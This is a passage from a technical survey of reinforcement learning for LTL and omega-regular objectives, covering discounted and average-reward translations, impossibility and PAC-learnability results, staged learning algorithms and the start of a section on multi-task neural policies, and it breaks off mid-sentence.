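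Limited numerical precision can still cause errors. Hahn and colleagues built an environment with one decision between two chains of states. The first chain has accepting transitions throughout but ends in a rejecting component. The second has none until it ends in an accepting component. Every z should work, because the second chain satisfies the formula with probability 1. But if the first chain had 20 accepting transitions, z = 0.5 would give it a value less than one millionth below 1. For small z, Q-learning with 20,000 episodes of 80 steps rated the chains as equally good, and the resulting mixture of the two satisfied the formula with probability 0.5. As z approached 1, this probability jumped to 1. The estimate for the first chain fell to 0, its true probability of satisfying the formula, only at z = 0.9999.

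As in value iteration, correct values don't always identify a good policy, because a useless loop can have the same value as an accepting one. Hahn and colleagues therefore choose randomly among all actions with the highest value, which ensures that the policy keeps taking the accepting loop. On 21 models with up to 122 environment states, a model checker confirmed the probabilities their tool had learned.

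### Two discount factors

Reaching a goal without discounting brings back the spurious solutions that loops cause in value iteration. Bozkurt and colleagues point out that if all estimates start at 1, Q-learning can't lower any of them. Their scheme replaces the goal with rewards and discounts:

- an accepting pair pays 1 − g_B and has the discount factor g_B;
- every other pair pays nothing and has the discount factor g.

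If g were 1, a path with N visits would have the return (1 − g_B) · (1 + g_B + ... + g_B^(N−1)) = 1 − g_B^N, which is the same quantity as before with z = g_B. Setting g slightly below 1 makes the solution unique, but the gaps between visits then reduce the return.

For policy A, one accepting step is followed by nine others, so its return v satisfies v = (1 − g_B) + g_B · g^9 · v. This gives

v = (1 − g_B) / (1 − g_B · g^9).

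Policy B's expected return is 0.5 for every g, because its successful runs never leave the accepting pairs. With g_B = 0.99, A's return depends strongly on g:

| g | (1 − g)/(1 − g_B) | Return of A | Return of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.105 | 0.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 0.530 | 0.5 |
| 0.9999 | 0.01 | 0.918 | 0.5 |
| 0.99999 | 0.001 | 0.991 | 0.5 |

In the first row, the two discount factors are equal, so the reward is the original failing one multiplied by 0.01. A's return is roughly 1/(1 + 9r), where r is the ratio in the second column, which is why Bozkurt and colleagues require the ratio to tend to 0. They also require g_B to tend to 1, because a run that fails after N visits can still have a return of up to 1 − g_B^N, which is 0.63 when g_B = 0.99 and N = 100.

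Under these conditions, they prove that the expected return of every policy tends to its acceptance probability. Since there are finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, the one with the highest return also maximises the acceptance probability once g is above some threshold below 1. They tested the scheme with g_B = 0.99 and g = 0.99999 on a grid where a robot had to settle in a or b and avoid every cell labelled c. The product had 80 states, and training took 100,000 episodes. The learned policy took a route that succeeded with probability 1, although it was longer than the shortest route to safety, which would have entered a forbidden cell with probability 0.2.

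### Eventual discounting and its error bound

Voloshin and colleagues use a single discount factor but apply it only at accepting pairs, a method they call eventual discounting. Each visit earns a reward of 1, so a path with N visits returns 1 + g + ... + g^(N−1) = (1 − g^N)/(1 − g), which is the earlier quantity divided by 1 − g. Policy A gets 1/(1 − g) and policy B gets half of that, so the ranking is correct for every g. As with the goal state, undiscounted loops between visits can create spurious solutions.

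Their error bound makes the dependence on g explicit. Let O be the average number of accepting visits on the runs of a policy that fail. They prove that (1 − g) times the policy's expected return is never below its acceptance probability and exceeds it by at most O · ln(1/g). The policy with the highest return therefore falls short of the best acceptance probability by at most

2 · ln(1/g) · sup O,

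where sup O is the least upper bound of O over all the policies under consideration. If sup O is 10 and g is 0.99, the shortfall is at most about 0.2. The factor of 2 is unnecessary because the error is only ever in one direction, so 0.1 is also a valid bound.

For a finite product, it is enough to consider deterministic memoryless policies, and sup O is then finite. If randomised policies are included, sup O can be infinite. In the corridor where the right room has no exit, a policy that turns left with probability p visits a on average p/(1 − p) times before it fails GF a, and this number grows without limit as p approaches 1. The policy that always turns left still has the highest return, but the bound can't prove this because sup O is infinite.

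Voloshin and colleagues argue that computers have finite precision, so the number of policies is always finite in practice. The bound is then finite but not necessarily useful. If p can be as high as 1 − 10^−7, the bound is uninformative unless g is within about 10^−7 of 1.

### A counter for accepting visits

Shao and Kwiatkowska let the reward depend on the counter of accepting visits in their product, whose value n stops at a maximum K. A visit pays R_n, which is at most some bound U, and has the discount factor 1 − R_n. All other steps have the discount factor g. If g were 1, a path with N visits would return

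1 − (1 − R_0)(1 − R_1) ... (1 − R_(N−1)).

This tends to 1 for infinitely many visits if R_K is positive. The scheme by Bozkurt and colleagues is the special case with a constant reward of 1 − g_B.

In the experiments, R_n is U · n/K, so early visits give small rewards. With U = 0.1 and K = 10, a run that fails after ten visits collects at most 0.37, compared with 0.65 if every visit gave a reward of 0.1. This helps in environments where some accepting pairs are easy to find but lead to a dead end. The best policy doesn't depend on the counter, so the learner stores its estimates only for pairs of environment and automaton states.

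Shao and Kwiatkowska also propose making U as small as 1/C, where C is the expected number of accepting visits before a run enters a rejecting component. They assume that the best policy's satisfaction probability exceeds the others' by about 0.5. With constant rewards, this U is too large. A policy that makes exactly C visits and then fails can collect 1 − (1 − 1/C)^C, which is always more than 0.63, so it can beat a policy that satisfies the formula with probability 0.5. Setting U below d/C and then choosing g close enough to 1 would be enough, where d is again the gap between the best policy and the next best, and C is now the largest expected number of visits under any policy.

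If C is unknown, the suggested substitute is |S|/p_min, where p_min is the smallest positive transition probability, but C can be much larger. Suppose a process starts in an accepting state, returns there whenever a fair coin lands tails, and reaches a dead end only after ten heads in a row. It has 11 states and p_min is 1/2, so |S|/p_min is 22, but the process visits the accepting state 1,024 times on average before reaching the dead end.

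### Counterfactual updates

Accepting visits are often rare, so a learner rewarded only for them may take a long time to find its first reward. Shao and Kwiatkowska speed this up, as do Voloshin and colleagues, by using the automaton, which is known even though the environment isn't. When the robot moves from s to s', the learner can calculate where the automaton would have gone from each of its states q. One real step then provides an update for every pair (s,q), including pairs the robot has never visited. Voloshin and colleagues also add updates for all the automaton's jumps.

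When a robot must alternate between two zones, it normally has to complete a full round before it receives a reward. With counterfactual updates, it also learns what would have happened if it had already visited the first zone, so it can learn the two halves of the round separately. Voloshin and colleagues tested this in grid worlds, a continuous plane and a driving simulator. The updates clearly sped up learning in all but the simulator.

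Shao and Kwiatkowska measured the effects of the counter and the counterfactual updates in three environments, running each method 100 times with U = 0.1 and g = 0.99. They compared these techniques with the schemes by Hahn and colleagues and by Bozkurt and colleagues, and with an earlier reward by Hasanbeig and colleagues that does not guarantee optimality.

The first environment was a grid with misleading accepting states and a random gate on the only route to success. The counter and the counterfactual updates together learned fastest, while the reward by Hasanbeig and colleagues failed to converge. The second was an 8 × 8 frozen lake, where the robot moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. It has to keep returning to one of two camps without falling into a hole. Both variants with counterfactual updates found the optimal policy after about 150,000 steps, while the three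 earlier methods had barely started to converge after 1.2 million.

The third was an office with icy patches, where the robot could either patrol a corridor or first write letters and then go back and forth between tea and work. Counterfactual updates made each step more expensive but reduced the total time:

| Method | Time for 6 million steps | Time to convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Counter | 170.9 s | 96.8 s |
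| Counterfactual updates | 206.3 s | 70.2 s |
| Both | 236.1 s | 27.5 s |

On the grid with the gate, U = 0.5 or g = 0.9 prevented the method from finding the optimal policy, but U = 0.01 or g = 0.995 did not. The default values suit tasks with short gaps between visits. With a constant reward of 0.1 and g = 0.99, policy A would return 0.56, barely more than policy B.

### Why no discount factor works for every environment

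All these schemes need parameters close enough to 1, or rewards small enough, for the particular environment. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, show that some dependence on the environment is unavoidable. They consider translations that take the states, actions, labels and formula, but not the transition probabilities, and produce a reward machine and a discount factor. A translation preserves optimality if, whatever the transition probabilities are, every policy with the highest return also has the highest satisfaction probability. They prove that no translation to discounted rewards preserves optimality for all LTL formulas.

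A small change to the running example shows why. Suppose "stay" in s2 leads to s3 with unknown probability p and back to s2 otherwise, and the formula is FG a or FG b.

- If p is 0, "go" is best, with 0.9 against 0.8 for "try".
- If p is positive, however small, every path in s2 eventually leaves. "Go" then satisfies the formula with probability 0.6, so "try" is best.

For any reward machine and any discount factor below 1, the return of "try" doesn't depend on p, because "try" never leads to s2. The return of "go" changes continuously with p, because a tiny p matters only in the distant future, where discounting makes all rewards negligible. To preserve optimality, "go" must return less than "try" for every positive p, so by continuity "go" can't return more than "try" at p = 0. But optimality requires "go" to return more at p = 0, so no combination of reward machine and discount factor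 is correct for every p.

The schemes above don't contradict this, because the parameters they need depend on p. With p = 0.001 and z = 0.99, the goal-state scheme gives "go" a value of about 0.87 and "try" a value of 0.80, so it picks "go", the wrong action. To pick the right one when p is small, it needs a z above roughly 1 − 2p, which is 0.998 here. The proofs show that a suitable value exists for each environment but, as Alur and colleagues note, don't provide a way to compute it when the probabilities are unknown.

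Changing the environment, as the goal state does, doesn't completely remove the difficulty. Alur and colleagues also consider reductions that change the environment, and they require these reductions to be robust, meaning that nearly optimal policies for the rewards are nearly optimal for the formula. They prove that no such reduction to discounted rewards exists, even for reaching a goal or avoiding a danger.

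*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* points out that learning becomes slower and less stable as the discount factor approaches 1, which is a drawback of choosing an extremely high discount factor to be safe.

### Average reward and the need for memory

The average reward per step does not depend on any finite beginning of a path, so it can change as abruptly as the satisfaction probability. In the modified example, a path that reaches s2 has the long-run average of s2 if p is 0, but that of s3 if p is positive.

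Averaging alone isn't enough, since a reward of 1 per accepting visit still gives policy B five times as much as policy A. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that no reward based only on the current transition works in general, even if the designer knows all the transition probabilities. In its example, a car has to visit a petrol station exactly once and can otherwise wait at home. A successful car eventually waits at home forever, so its average reward equals the reward for waiting there. A car that never leaves home gets the same average but fails the task.

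A translation that preserves optimality exists if the reward is given by a reward machine, which can record whether the car has been to the station. The construction is easiest to follow if the designer knows which transitions are possible, though not their probabilities. It uses the product with a deterministic Rabin automaton, so it needs no epsilon-actions. The reward machine tracks the automaton's state and gives a reward of 1 for each step that the run stays in an accepting end component. The average reward of an accepting run can therefore be 1 however rare its accepting visits are.

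Rewarding every step in any accepting component would also reward some policies that fail the task. Suppose the task is GF a and the corridor has an action "wait". The corridor and the left room form an accepting component, but a policy could wait in the corridor forever without visiting a. The construction therefore selects accepting components with exactly one action per state, such as "turn left" in the corridor and "return" in the room. Only a path that eventually follows one of these components forever gets an average reward of 1. At most |S| · |Q| such components are needed to cover all the relevant pairs.

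*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* then extends the result to environments where even the possible transitions are unknown. Alur and colleagues had proved that such a translation is impossible for reward machines that read only labels, but the machine in this paper also reads states and actions. The learner maximises the average reward by approximately solving a sequence of discounted problems, so it approaches an optimal policy only in the limit.

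### Resetting the automaton during one long run

A learner that makes a wrong jump can only recover in the next episode, so a robot that learns during a single uninterrupted run cannot recover. Suppose the robot can stay in or leave either room of the corridor, and its task is FG a or FG b. If it jumps to q1 and then leaves room a, the automaton enters the sink and stays there, even though the robot could still reach and stay in either room.

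*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* solves this by adding an epsilon-action that resets the automaton to its initial state. Accepting transitions give a reward of 1, resets give a penalty, and everything else gives 0. The method assumes that the environment is communicating, meaning every state is reachable from every other under some policy. It also assumes that the formula is an absolute liveness property, meaning that adding any finite beginning to a satisfying trace gives another satisfying trace. The formula FG a or FG b has this property, but (not b) U a doesn't, because a trace that starts with {b} violates the formula.

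The resets make the product communicating too, because the robot can return to s0, reset the automaton and start again. Known algorithms for average rewards, such as Differential Q-learning, need this condition to guarantee convergence. A finite number of resets doesn't change the average reward, and whatever happened before the last reset can't violate the formula. If the penalty is large enough, any memoryless policy that resets forever has a negative average, so it can't be optimal.

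More frequent visits still earn more reward, but under these assumptions the conflict between policies A and B disappears. If any policy can satisfy the formula with positive probability, the product has an accepting component, and a policy can reach it from anywhere with probability 1. The best satisfaction probability is therefore 0 or 1. A policy like B, which gets no reward half the time, can improve by returning to where the rewards are.

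The guarantee covers only memoryless policies on the product. With unlimited memory, a robot could stay in *a* for longer and longer stretches, with a brief exit and a reset after each one. It would earn the same average reward as a robot that stays in *a* forever, but it would violate FG *a*. The required penalty also depends on the unknown environment, because it has to outweigh the rewards a policy can collect between resets. In the experiments, a penalty of 1 was usually enough, but one environment needed 150.

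### Experiments with average reward

The main experiment compared the average-reward method with the goal-state scheme and the two-discount scheme in a single run without episodes. For each method and environment, it sampled 200 combinations of settings and trained each for 10 million steps. In many environments, the two older schemes failed with every combination. The average-reward method found a policy with satisfaction probability 1 in every environment with at least some combinations.

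A second comparison allowed the older schemes to restart episodes, while the average-reward method still had to recover from its own mistakes. With all settings tuned by hand, these were some of the training times in seconds, averaged over five runs:

| Environment | Product states | Average reward, no restarts | Goal state | Two discounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| frozenSmall | 64 | 0.99 | 20.23 | 9.88 |
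| windy | 366 | 1.40 | 1.81 | 2.61 |
| adverse | 507 | 8.51 | 7.09 | 12.56 |
| doublegrid | 5,183 | 16.43 | 3.45 | 3.09 |
| busyRingMC4 | 15,426 | 6.08 | 3.94 | 2.33 |

The average-reward method was fastest on three of the ten environments, tied on one and slowest on three. It was slowest on both of the largest products, so its main advantage is that it doesn't need restarts.

Average rewards can also express a second objective, such as low energy use, to optimise among the policies that satisfy the formula. When the two goals conflict, the best policy may need infinite memory. Suppose the task is GF a, but only a state without the label a gives a reward, which is 1 per step. A policy that spends k steps there before each visit to a state labelled a gets an average reward of k/(k + 2). Any fixed k gives less than 1, but a policy with infinite memory can keep increasing k, reaching an average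 of 1 while still satisfying the formula.

*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* adds one bit of memory to combine a temporal formula with an average-reward objective. While the bit is 0, the agent collects the ordinary reward. At each step, the bit switches to 1 with a small probability β, after which every step is penalised until the agent takes an accepting transition, which resets the bit to 0. If β is small enough and the penalties are large enough, the learned policy satisfies the formula with the highest possible probability and comes as close as desired to the best average reward. Letting β shrink to 0 while the policy runs closes the remaining gap.

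In seven test environments, the learned policies satisfied the formula with probability 1. In the two-state example, the average was 0.999, compared with an optimum of 1. In five others, it was within 0.004 of the optimum, and in "vessels" it was −0.1, compared with an optimum of 0.

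## What learning from samples can and cannot guarantee

The reward schemes in the previous section work only if their parameters suit the transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know. Learning without rewards also depends on these probabilities. Unless a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the formula holds, no learning method can guarantee a nearly optimal policy after a number of samples set in advance.

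In a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, the user chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. After N samples, each a single observed transition, the learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a policy whose satisfaction probability is within ε of the maximum. N may depend on ε, δ, the formula and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities.

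A guarantee in the limit is weaker because it does not ensure how good the policy is at any particular step. The learner outputs an endless sequence of policies, and with probability 1 their satisfaction probabilities converge to the best achievable value. Alur and colleagues point out that algorithms with each kind of guarantee exist for discounted rewards.

### Two environments that look the same

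Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove the impossibility with a pair of environments that differ only in which action escapes from a loop. In this version, s0, s1 and s2 have the same labels as in the running example, and the process never leaves s1 (label a) or s2 (label b):

| | "left" in s0 | "right" in s0 |
|---|---|---|
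| Environment 1 | s1 (p), s0 (1 − p) | s2 (p), s0 (1 − p) |
| Environment 2 | s2 (p), s0 (1 − p) | s1 (p), s0 (1 − p) |

The task is (not b) U a. A policy that always goes left satisfies the formula with probability 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, however small p is. But both environments produce the same data as long as every sample leads back to s0.

The number of samples needed follows from this. With probability at least (1 − p)^N, none of the N samples leaves s0. The learner then chooses its policy in the same way in both environments. If ε is below 1/2, no policy is good enough in both, so the learner fails in at least one of them with probability 1/2 or more. Its overall failure probability there is at least (1 − p)^N / 2. For this to be at most δ, N must be at least

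ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p),

which is roughly ln(1/(2δ))/p when p is small. For δ = 0.1, this is about 1,600 samples if p is 0.001 and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no fixed N is enough. The argument also covers learners that can sample any action in any state without having to travel there.

Alur and colleagues independently proved that no PAC algorithm exists for safety tasks, which require the process to stay in safe states forever. They also show that very accurate estimates of the probabilities can still produce a useless policy. Suppose "stay" always keeps the process in a safe state and "jump" always leads to an unsafe one, so staying forever succeeds with probability 1. In a second environment, "stay" leads to the unsafe state with a tiny probability δ, and "jump" leads to a permanently safe state with probability δ. Staying forever now fails with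 probability 1, so the best policy jumps. A planner that mistook the first environment for the second would also jump, and would succeed with probability 0 instead of 1. Discounted returns don't have this problem because they change continuously with the probabilities.

### Which formulas escape

Yang and colleagues prove that a formula is PAC-learnable in all environments exactly when it is finitary. A formula is finitary if, for some number H, the first H letters of any trace determine whether the trace satisfies it. For example, "a and X a" is finitary with H = 2, but "(not b) U a", "GF a" and "FG a" are not finitary.

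To extend the argument to every other formula, they use traces that repeat a pattern forever, but where switching to a different continuation after any number of repetitions could change whether the formula holds. The trace ∅ ∅ ∅ ... violates (not b) U a, but switching to {a} forever would satisfy it. The trace {a} {a} {a} ... satisfies FG a, but switching to ∅ forever would violate it. Every formula that isn't finitary has such a trace. Labelling the loop in the two environments with the repeating pattern, and the states beyond the exits with the two possible continuations, gives the same problem as before.

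A deadline removes the difficulty because very rare transitions then hardly matter. If the task is to reach *a* within 100 steps and *p* is 0.0001, even the best policy succeeds with probability below 0.01. A learner with a tolerance of 0.01 can therefore ignore the exits. But the deadline has to come from the user, and the best policy for 100 steps may be poor for the original task.

Yang and colleagues also tested existing algorithms. For Q-learning with the two discount factors of Bozkurt and colleagues, they tried five values of p, from 0.1 down to 0.001, and estimated how often the learned policy was within 0.1 of the best. The number of samples needed to succeed 90% of the time rose steeply as p fell. They call the growth exponential, but each value of p was smaller than the last by a constant factor, so growth in proportion to 1/p would also look exponential across the five values.

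*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) describes such reward schemes as proxies that match the formula only in an unreachable limit of their parameters. Yang and colleagues conjecture that these proxies are PAC-learnable when the parameters are fixed, but this guarantee would apply only to the proxy and not to the formula.

### Knowledge that restores a guarantee

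The impossibility result allows p to take any value. A guarantee becomes possible if the learner knows a positive lower bound, p_min, on every nonzero transition probability, as Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger assumed in 2019. If an action can leave the loop, it does so with probability at least p_min, so the chance of seeing no exit in n samples of that action is at most (1 − p_min)^n. When p_min is 0.01, 688 samples reduce this chance to at most 0.001. If no exit occurs in those samples, the learner can treat the loop as permanent.

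The guarantee depends on the bound being correct. If the true exit probability is 0.0001, 688 samples miss the exit about 93% of the time, and the learner wrongly concludes that there is none. The algorithm by Ashok and colleagues can also stop after a set time and report how far its policy might be from optimal. Yang and colleagues point out that the reported error can be 1, which is uninformative.

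Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee (2024) instead use the expected conditional distance, the average number of steps to the target on runs that reach it. In the two environments above, this distance is 1/p for the right action, so an upper bound on it gives a lower bound on p. More generally, if successful runs of an optimal policy take D steps on average, at most a fraction ε of them take longer than D/ε steps. A deadline of D/ε steps therefore lowers the success probability by at most ε, and tasks with a deadline are learnable.

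The algorithm of Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2024) uses a parameter T related to the mixing time, which is roughly how long a policy takes to show its long-run behaviour. According to *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025), this algorithm needs about |S|³|A|T³/ε⁴ samples in total, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Halving the tolerance ε multiplies this by 16.

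### The price of finding end components

Wagner and colleagues study tasks that require an agent to visit a set of states infinitely often, sometimes with a second requirement of the same kind. For example, a robot might have to maximise the probability of visiting a work site infinitely often, while returning to its charger infinitely often with probability at least 0.9.

The second requirement changes which policies suffice. If the work site and the charger lie at opposite ends of a corridor, no deterministic memoryless policy keeps visiting both, as with GF a and GF b earlier. Choosing between two such policies at the start doesn't help, because each run still visits only one end. Wagner and colleagues prove that it is enough to choose at random, once at the start, between two deterministic policies with one extra bit of memory that records which of the two sets the robot visited last.

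Their learner can sample any action in any state. It first identifies the maximal end components, then collapses them and solves an average-reward problem on the result. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, it needs

1/p + B/ε²

samples for each pair of state and action. Here p is a lower bound on certain nonzero transition probabilities, and B is an upper bound on the expected time that a deterministic memoryless policy takes to enter a bottom component. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better, even with only one requirement. An earlier algorithm by Voloshin and others needed about 1/p_min + |S|²B/ε⁴. With 100 states and ε = 0.1, its second term is a million times larger.

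The term 1/p accounts for the samples needed to identify the end components. Knowing B isn't enough. Suppose s1 and s2 in the two environments lead back to s0, and the task is changed to GF a. Going left forever still succeeds with probability 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second. Every policy reaches its bottom component within one step, so B is 1 however small p is, but the learner still needs about 1/p samples to discover which action can lead to a. A learner that maximises the average reward for being in a can ignore the difference, because that reward would be tiny in either case.

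Wagner and colleagues need only B/ε² samples for reaching a target that the process never leaves. Rare exits still require many samples, because escaping from s0 in the original two environments takes 1/p steps on average, so B is 1/p.

### Guessing the smallest probability in stages

If the smallest transition probability is unknown, a learner can guess it and keep lowering the guess. Palasamudram and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm for reaching a target, to which the planning problem for any LTL formula reduces once the accepting end components of the product are known. In stage k, the algorithm uses 2^−k for three quantities: the guess for the smallest probability, the tolerance and the allowed failure probability. Each stage has these steps:

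1. Simulate the environment many times, mostly taking the actions that looked best in the previous stage but sometimes exploring at random.
2. Estimate each transition probability cautiously, by subtracting an error margin from the observed frequency.
3. Collapse the end components, accepting a loop as permanent only after enough samples to rule out exits as likely as the current guess.
4. Compute lower and upper bounds on the best probability of success, and output a deterministic memoryless policy.

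The algorithm subtracts an error margin from each estimated transition probability, then counts the removed probability as failure for the lower bound and as success for the upper bound. Suppose the task is to reach s1, and "try" leads to s1 in 800 of 1,000 samples and to s3 in the other 200. With a 1% chance of error per transition, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 0.051. The cautious estimates are 0.749 for s1 and 0.149 for s3, which leaves 0.103 unassigned. Once the algorithm has recognised s3 as a dead end, the bounds on the success probability of "try" are about 0.749 and 0.851.

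The proof that the policies become optimal uses the fact that the guess eventually falls below the true smallest probability. From then on, with enough simulations, the policy in stage k is within 2^−k of the best with probability at least 1 − 2^−k. Once 2^−k is also smaller than the gap between the best and next-best success probabilities of deterministic memoryless policies, a policy within that tolerance must be exactly optimal. For (not b) U a in the running example, the smallest probability is 0.1 and the gap is 0.2, so both conditions hold from stage 4, where 2^−k is 0.0625.

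The last part uses the Borel–Cantelli lemma: if the probabilities of a sequence of events have a finite sum, then with probability 1 only finitely many of the events occur. The failure probabilities 2^−k have a finite sum, so with probability 1 the failures eventually stop and every later policy is optimal. In the running example, the probability of any failure from stage 11 onwards is at most 2^−11 + 2^−12 + ... = 2^−10, or about 0.1%. Failure probabilities of 1/k would also shrink to 0, but their sum is infinite, so the lemma wouldn't apply.

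### Why the learner can't tell when it has finished

The stage at which both conditions hold depends on the smallest probability and the gap, both of which are unknown to the learner. The bounds don't show whether that stage has been reached. In the two environments with the loop, an early guess may be much larger than p. If no sample has left s0, the algorithm can then wrongly classify s0 as a permanent dead end and set both bounds to 0. The bounds agree, but the best success probability is 1.

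Palasamudram and colleagues derive a lower bound on the gap for environments with rational probabilities. It requires a number D, the largest common denominator of the probabilities for any one action in any one state:

(2D)^(−2|A||S|) · 2^(−2|S|).

This is far too small to be useful. When the automaton reads L(s'), the product for (not b) U a has four reachable pairs. There are three actions, and D is 10.

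With these values the bound guarantees optimal policies only from about stage 112, although stage 4 is enough.

The required number of simulations is similarly pessimistic, because the proof assumes that the rarest transition might occur in a run with a probability of only (μ · 2^−k / |A|)^|S|, where μ is the share of random exploration. In stage 4 of the running example, with μ = 0.5, that is one run in 85 million, but "go" actually leads to s3 in at least one run in 40. Palasamudram and colleagues call the theoretical number astronomically large and replace it with one that grows with k² and the number of states discovered so far. They also use a simpler test for loops and stop when the bounds no longer improve much, so the proof doesn't cover the program they tested.

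They ran it ten times on each of nine standard benchmarks, with a limit of 36 hours per run. These are six of the results:

| Benchmark | States | Best probability | Learned policy | Stage reached | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJ 3 | 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 55 |
| Philosophers 3 | 956 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 35,487 |
| Rabin 3 | 27,766 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 453,868 |
| Pacman | 498 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 7 | 9,950,147 |
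| CSMA 2-2 | 1,038 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 2 | 569,282,328 |
| Zeroconf | 670 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1 | 11,732 |

Across all nine benchmarks, the median stage at which policies stopped improving was stage 2. On Rabin 3, the program had visited only 3.9% of the states by then. The program found good policies much earlier than it could prove they were good. On Philosophers 3, for example, the bounds began to converge only around stage 16. Zeroconf tests very little, because the maximum probability is so close to 0 that any policy would be close to optimal.

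### Learning without a model

The staged algorithm stores an estimate for every transition it has seen. Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, avoid this by using Q-learning without a discount factor. Estimates start at 0, target states keep the value 1 and dead ends keep the value 0. They prove that the estimates converge to the correct values with probability 1, and that the policy that takes the action with the highest estimate is eventually optimal. The proof assumes that end components contain only target states and dead ends.

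Under this assumption, every policy eventually reaches a target or a dead end. If T is the longest expected time to do so from any state, a full update with the true probabilities multiplies a suitably weighted error by at most 1 − 1/T. This bound replaces the discount factor in the usual proof. In the two environments with the loop, T is 1/p, so learning slows as p shrinks, as the impossibility result requires.

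In the experiments, a variant of the new method that updates each episode backwards from its end brought the estimated success probability within 0.01 of the true value on all nine benchmarks. The staged algorithm did so on only two. On one of these, IJ 3, it took 28 million samples, compared with 5 million for the new method. These results measure the accuracy of the estimate, not the quality of the policy, and Palasamudram and colleagues had found an optimal policy for IJ 3 after 55 samples.

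The benchmarks also favour the new method. Six of them have a best probability of 1, and the first successful episode sets the estimates along its whole path to exactly this value. In the running example, one lucky "go" would also give an estimate of 1 instead of 0.6. On Zeroconf, the final error equals the true value of 0.00002, so the estimate apparently never moved from 0. The two remaining benchmarks, Pacman and CSMA, took about 10,000 and 10 million samples.

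Three of the nine benchmarks had end components that violate the assumption, and Chang and Bansal collapsed these components before learning began. A learner in an unknown environment would have to find them first, a step for which Wagner and colleagues need 1/p samples.

### Average reward, regret and beliefs

The translation to average reward in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* already gave a guarantee in the limit for all LTL formulas. Palasamudram and colleagues argue that the guarantee for their staged algorithm is stronger, because its policies eventually become exactly optimal instead of only approaching the best value. There is no difference for algorithms that output only deterministic memoryless policies on the product. Such policies have only finitely many possible values, so values that converge to the best must eventually equal it. The staged algorithm's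 clearer advantage is that its proof identifies which properties of the environment determine when its policies become optimal.

Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2025) aim for low regret, which is the total shortfall from the best policy over all episodes so far. An algorithm is regret-free if its average regret per episode tends to 0. Palasamudram and colleagues object that such an algorithm may still use bad policies infinitely often. For example, it could fail in episodes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, with only 20 failures in the first million episodes. However, regret includes failures during learning, which matter if a real robot has to learn by acting, while a guarantee in the limit does not limit how many occur.

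Hau and Abate use beliefs about the transition probabilities to decide what to explore. Their planner works on triples of environment state, automaton state and belief. In small environments, the belief comes from counting. If each outcome of "go" starts with a count of 1, and s1, s2 and s3 then occur six times, three times and once, their estimated probabilities are 7/13, 4/13 and 2/13. Before simulating each future, the planner draws a possible set of transition probabilities from its belief, which lets it identify actions worth trying for the information they provide.

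They compared this with model-free learning on a slippery 10 × 10 grid and on pole balancing. One grid task was to visit two zones in order while avoiding a third. Their method satisfied this formula in 99.4% of tests after 75 training episodes, and the model-free method did so in 96.8% after 125. Another grid task was to visit two zones infinitely often. Their method completed 4.5 rounds per test after 300 episodes, and the model-free method completed 3.9 after 400. On pole balancing, both methods reached the maximum score, but theirs needed about 30% fewer episodes.

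Removing the automaton state from the planning reduced success on a task with three zones in sequence from 99.8% to 7.8%. Without extra rewards for progress through the automaton, the method succeeded only 5.7% of the time after 75 episodes and needed 175 episodes to converge.

A cautious variant checks one step ahead and takes its second-choice action if the first is too likely to violate the formula. After 40 episodes, it had committed 18.7 violations on average, compared with 21.5 without the check. The reported spread is about 2.6 for each figure, so this is weak evidence of an improvement.

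Hau and Abate write that their reward function automatically guarantees the highest satisfaction probability, but they don't prove it, and their reward is similar to the one by Hasanbeig and colleagues that lacks such a guarantee. A learner that keeps beliefs about the transition probabilities can't avoid the impossibility result either. If it starts with a count of 1 for each of the three states in the two environments with the loop, and tries each action n times without leaving s0, it assigns probability 1/(n + 3) to each exit of each action, so it has no reason to prefer left or right.

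## Neural policies, many formulas and unreliable labels

The learning methods described so far train a separate policy for each formula. If a warehouse robot has to fetch a different item, its automaton changes and training starts again. Multi-task methods train one neural policy that can follow formulas that were not used in training. The network receives the environment state, which may be a camera image or a list of distance readings, and a numerical description of the current automaton state. A program tracks the automaton during the run, so nobody has to build the product.

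Describing the automaton state to the network is the hard part, because a name like "q2" means something different in every automaton. The network needs an input that expresses what remains to be done from that state.

### From an automaton to a sequence of subgoals

Jackermeier and Abate describe an automaton state by the accepting runs that start from it. If there are any, at least one reaches a cycle containing an accepting state and repeats that cycle forever. Their method, DeepLTL, finds such runs by depth-first search. It follows the automaton's moves until they return to a state already on the path, and keeps the path if the resulting cycle contains an accepting state.

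Each path becomes a reach-avoid sequence, which has two sets of labels for every step from q_i to q_(i+1):

- the reach set contains the labels that move the automaton from q_i to q_(i+1);
- the avoid set contains the labels that move it from q_i to any third state.

For (not b) U a, the only path leads from "waiting" to "done" and stays there. In its first step, the reach set contains the labels {a} and {a,b}, and the avoid set contains the label {b}. The empty label is in neither set because it leaves the automaton in "waiting".

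Training needs no formulas. In each episode, the network receives a random sequence and gets a reward of 1 for completing it. If it meets a label from the current avoid set, it gets a reward of −1 and the episode ends. The first sequences have a single target, and later ones get longer as the policy improves. Training also produces a value function V(s,σ), which estimates the return from environment state s when the policy follows the sequence σ.

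When a new formula arrives, DeepLTL builds its LDBA and then repeats three steps:

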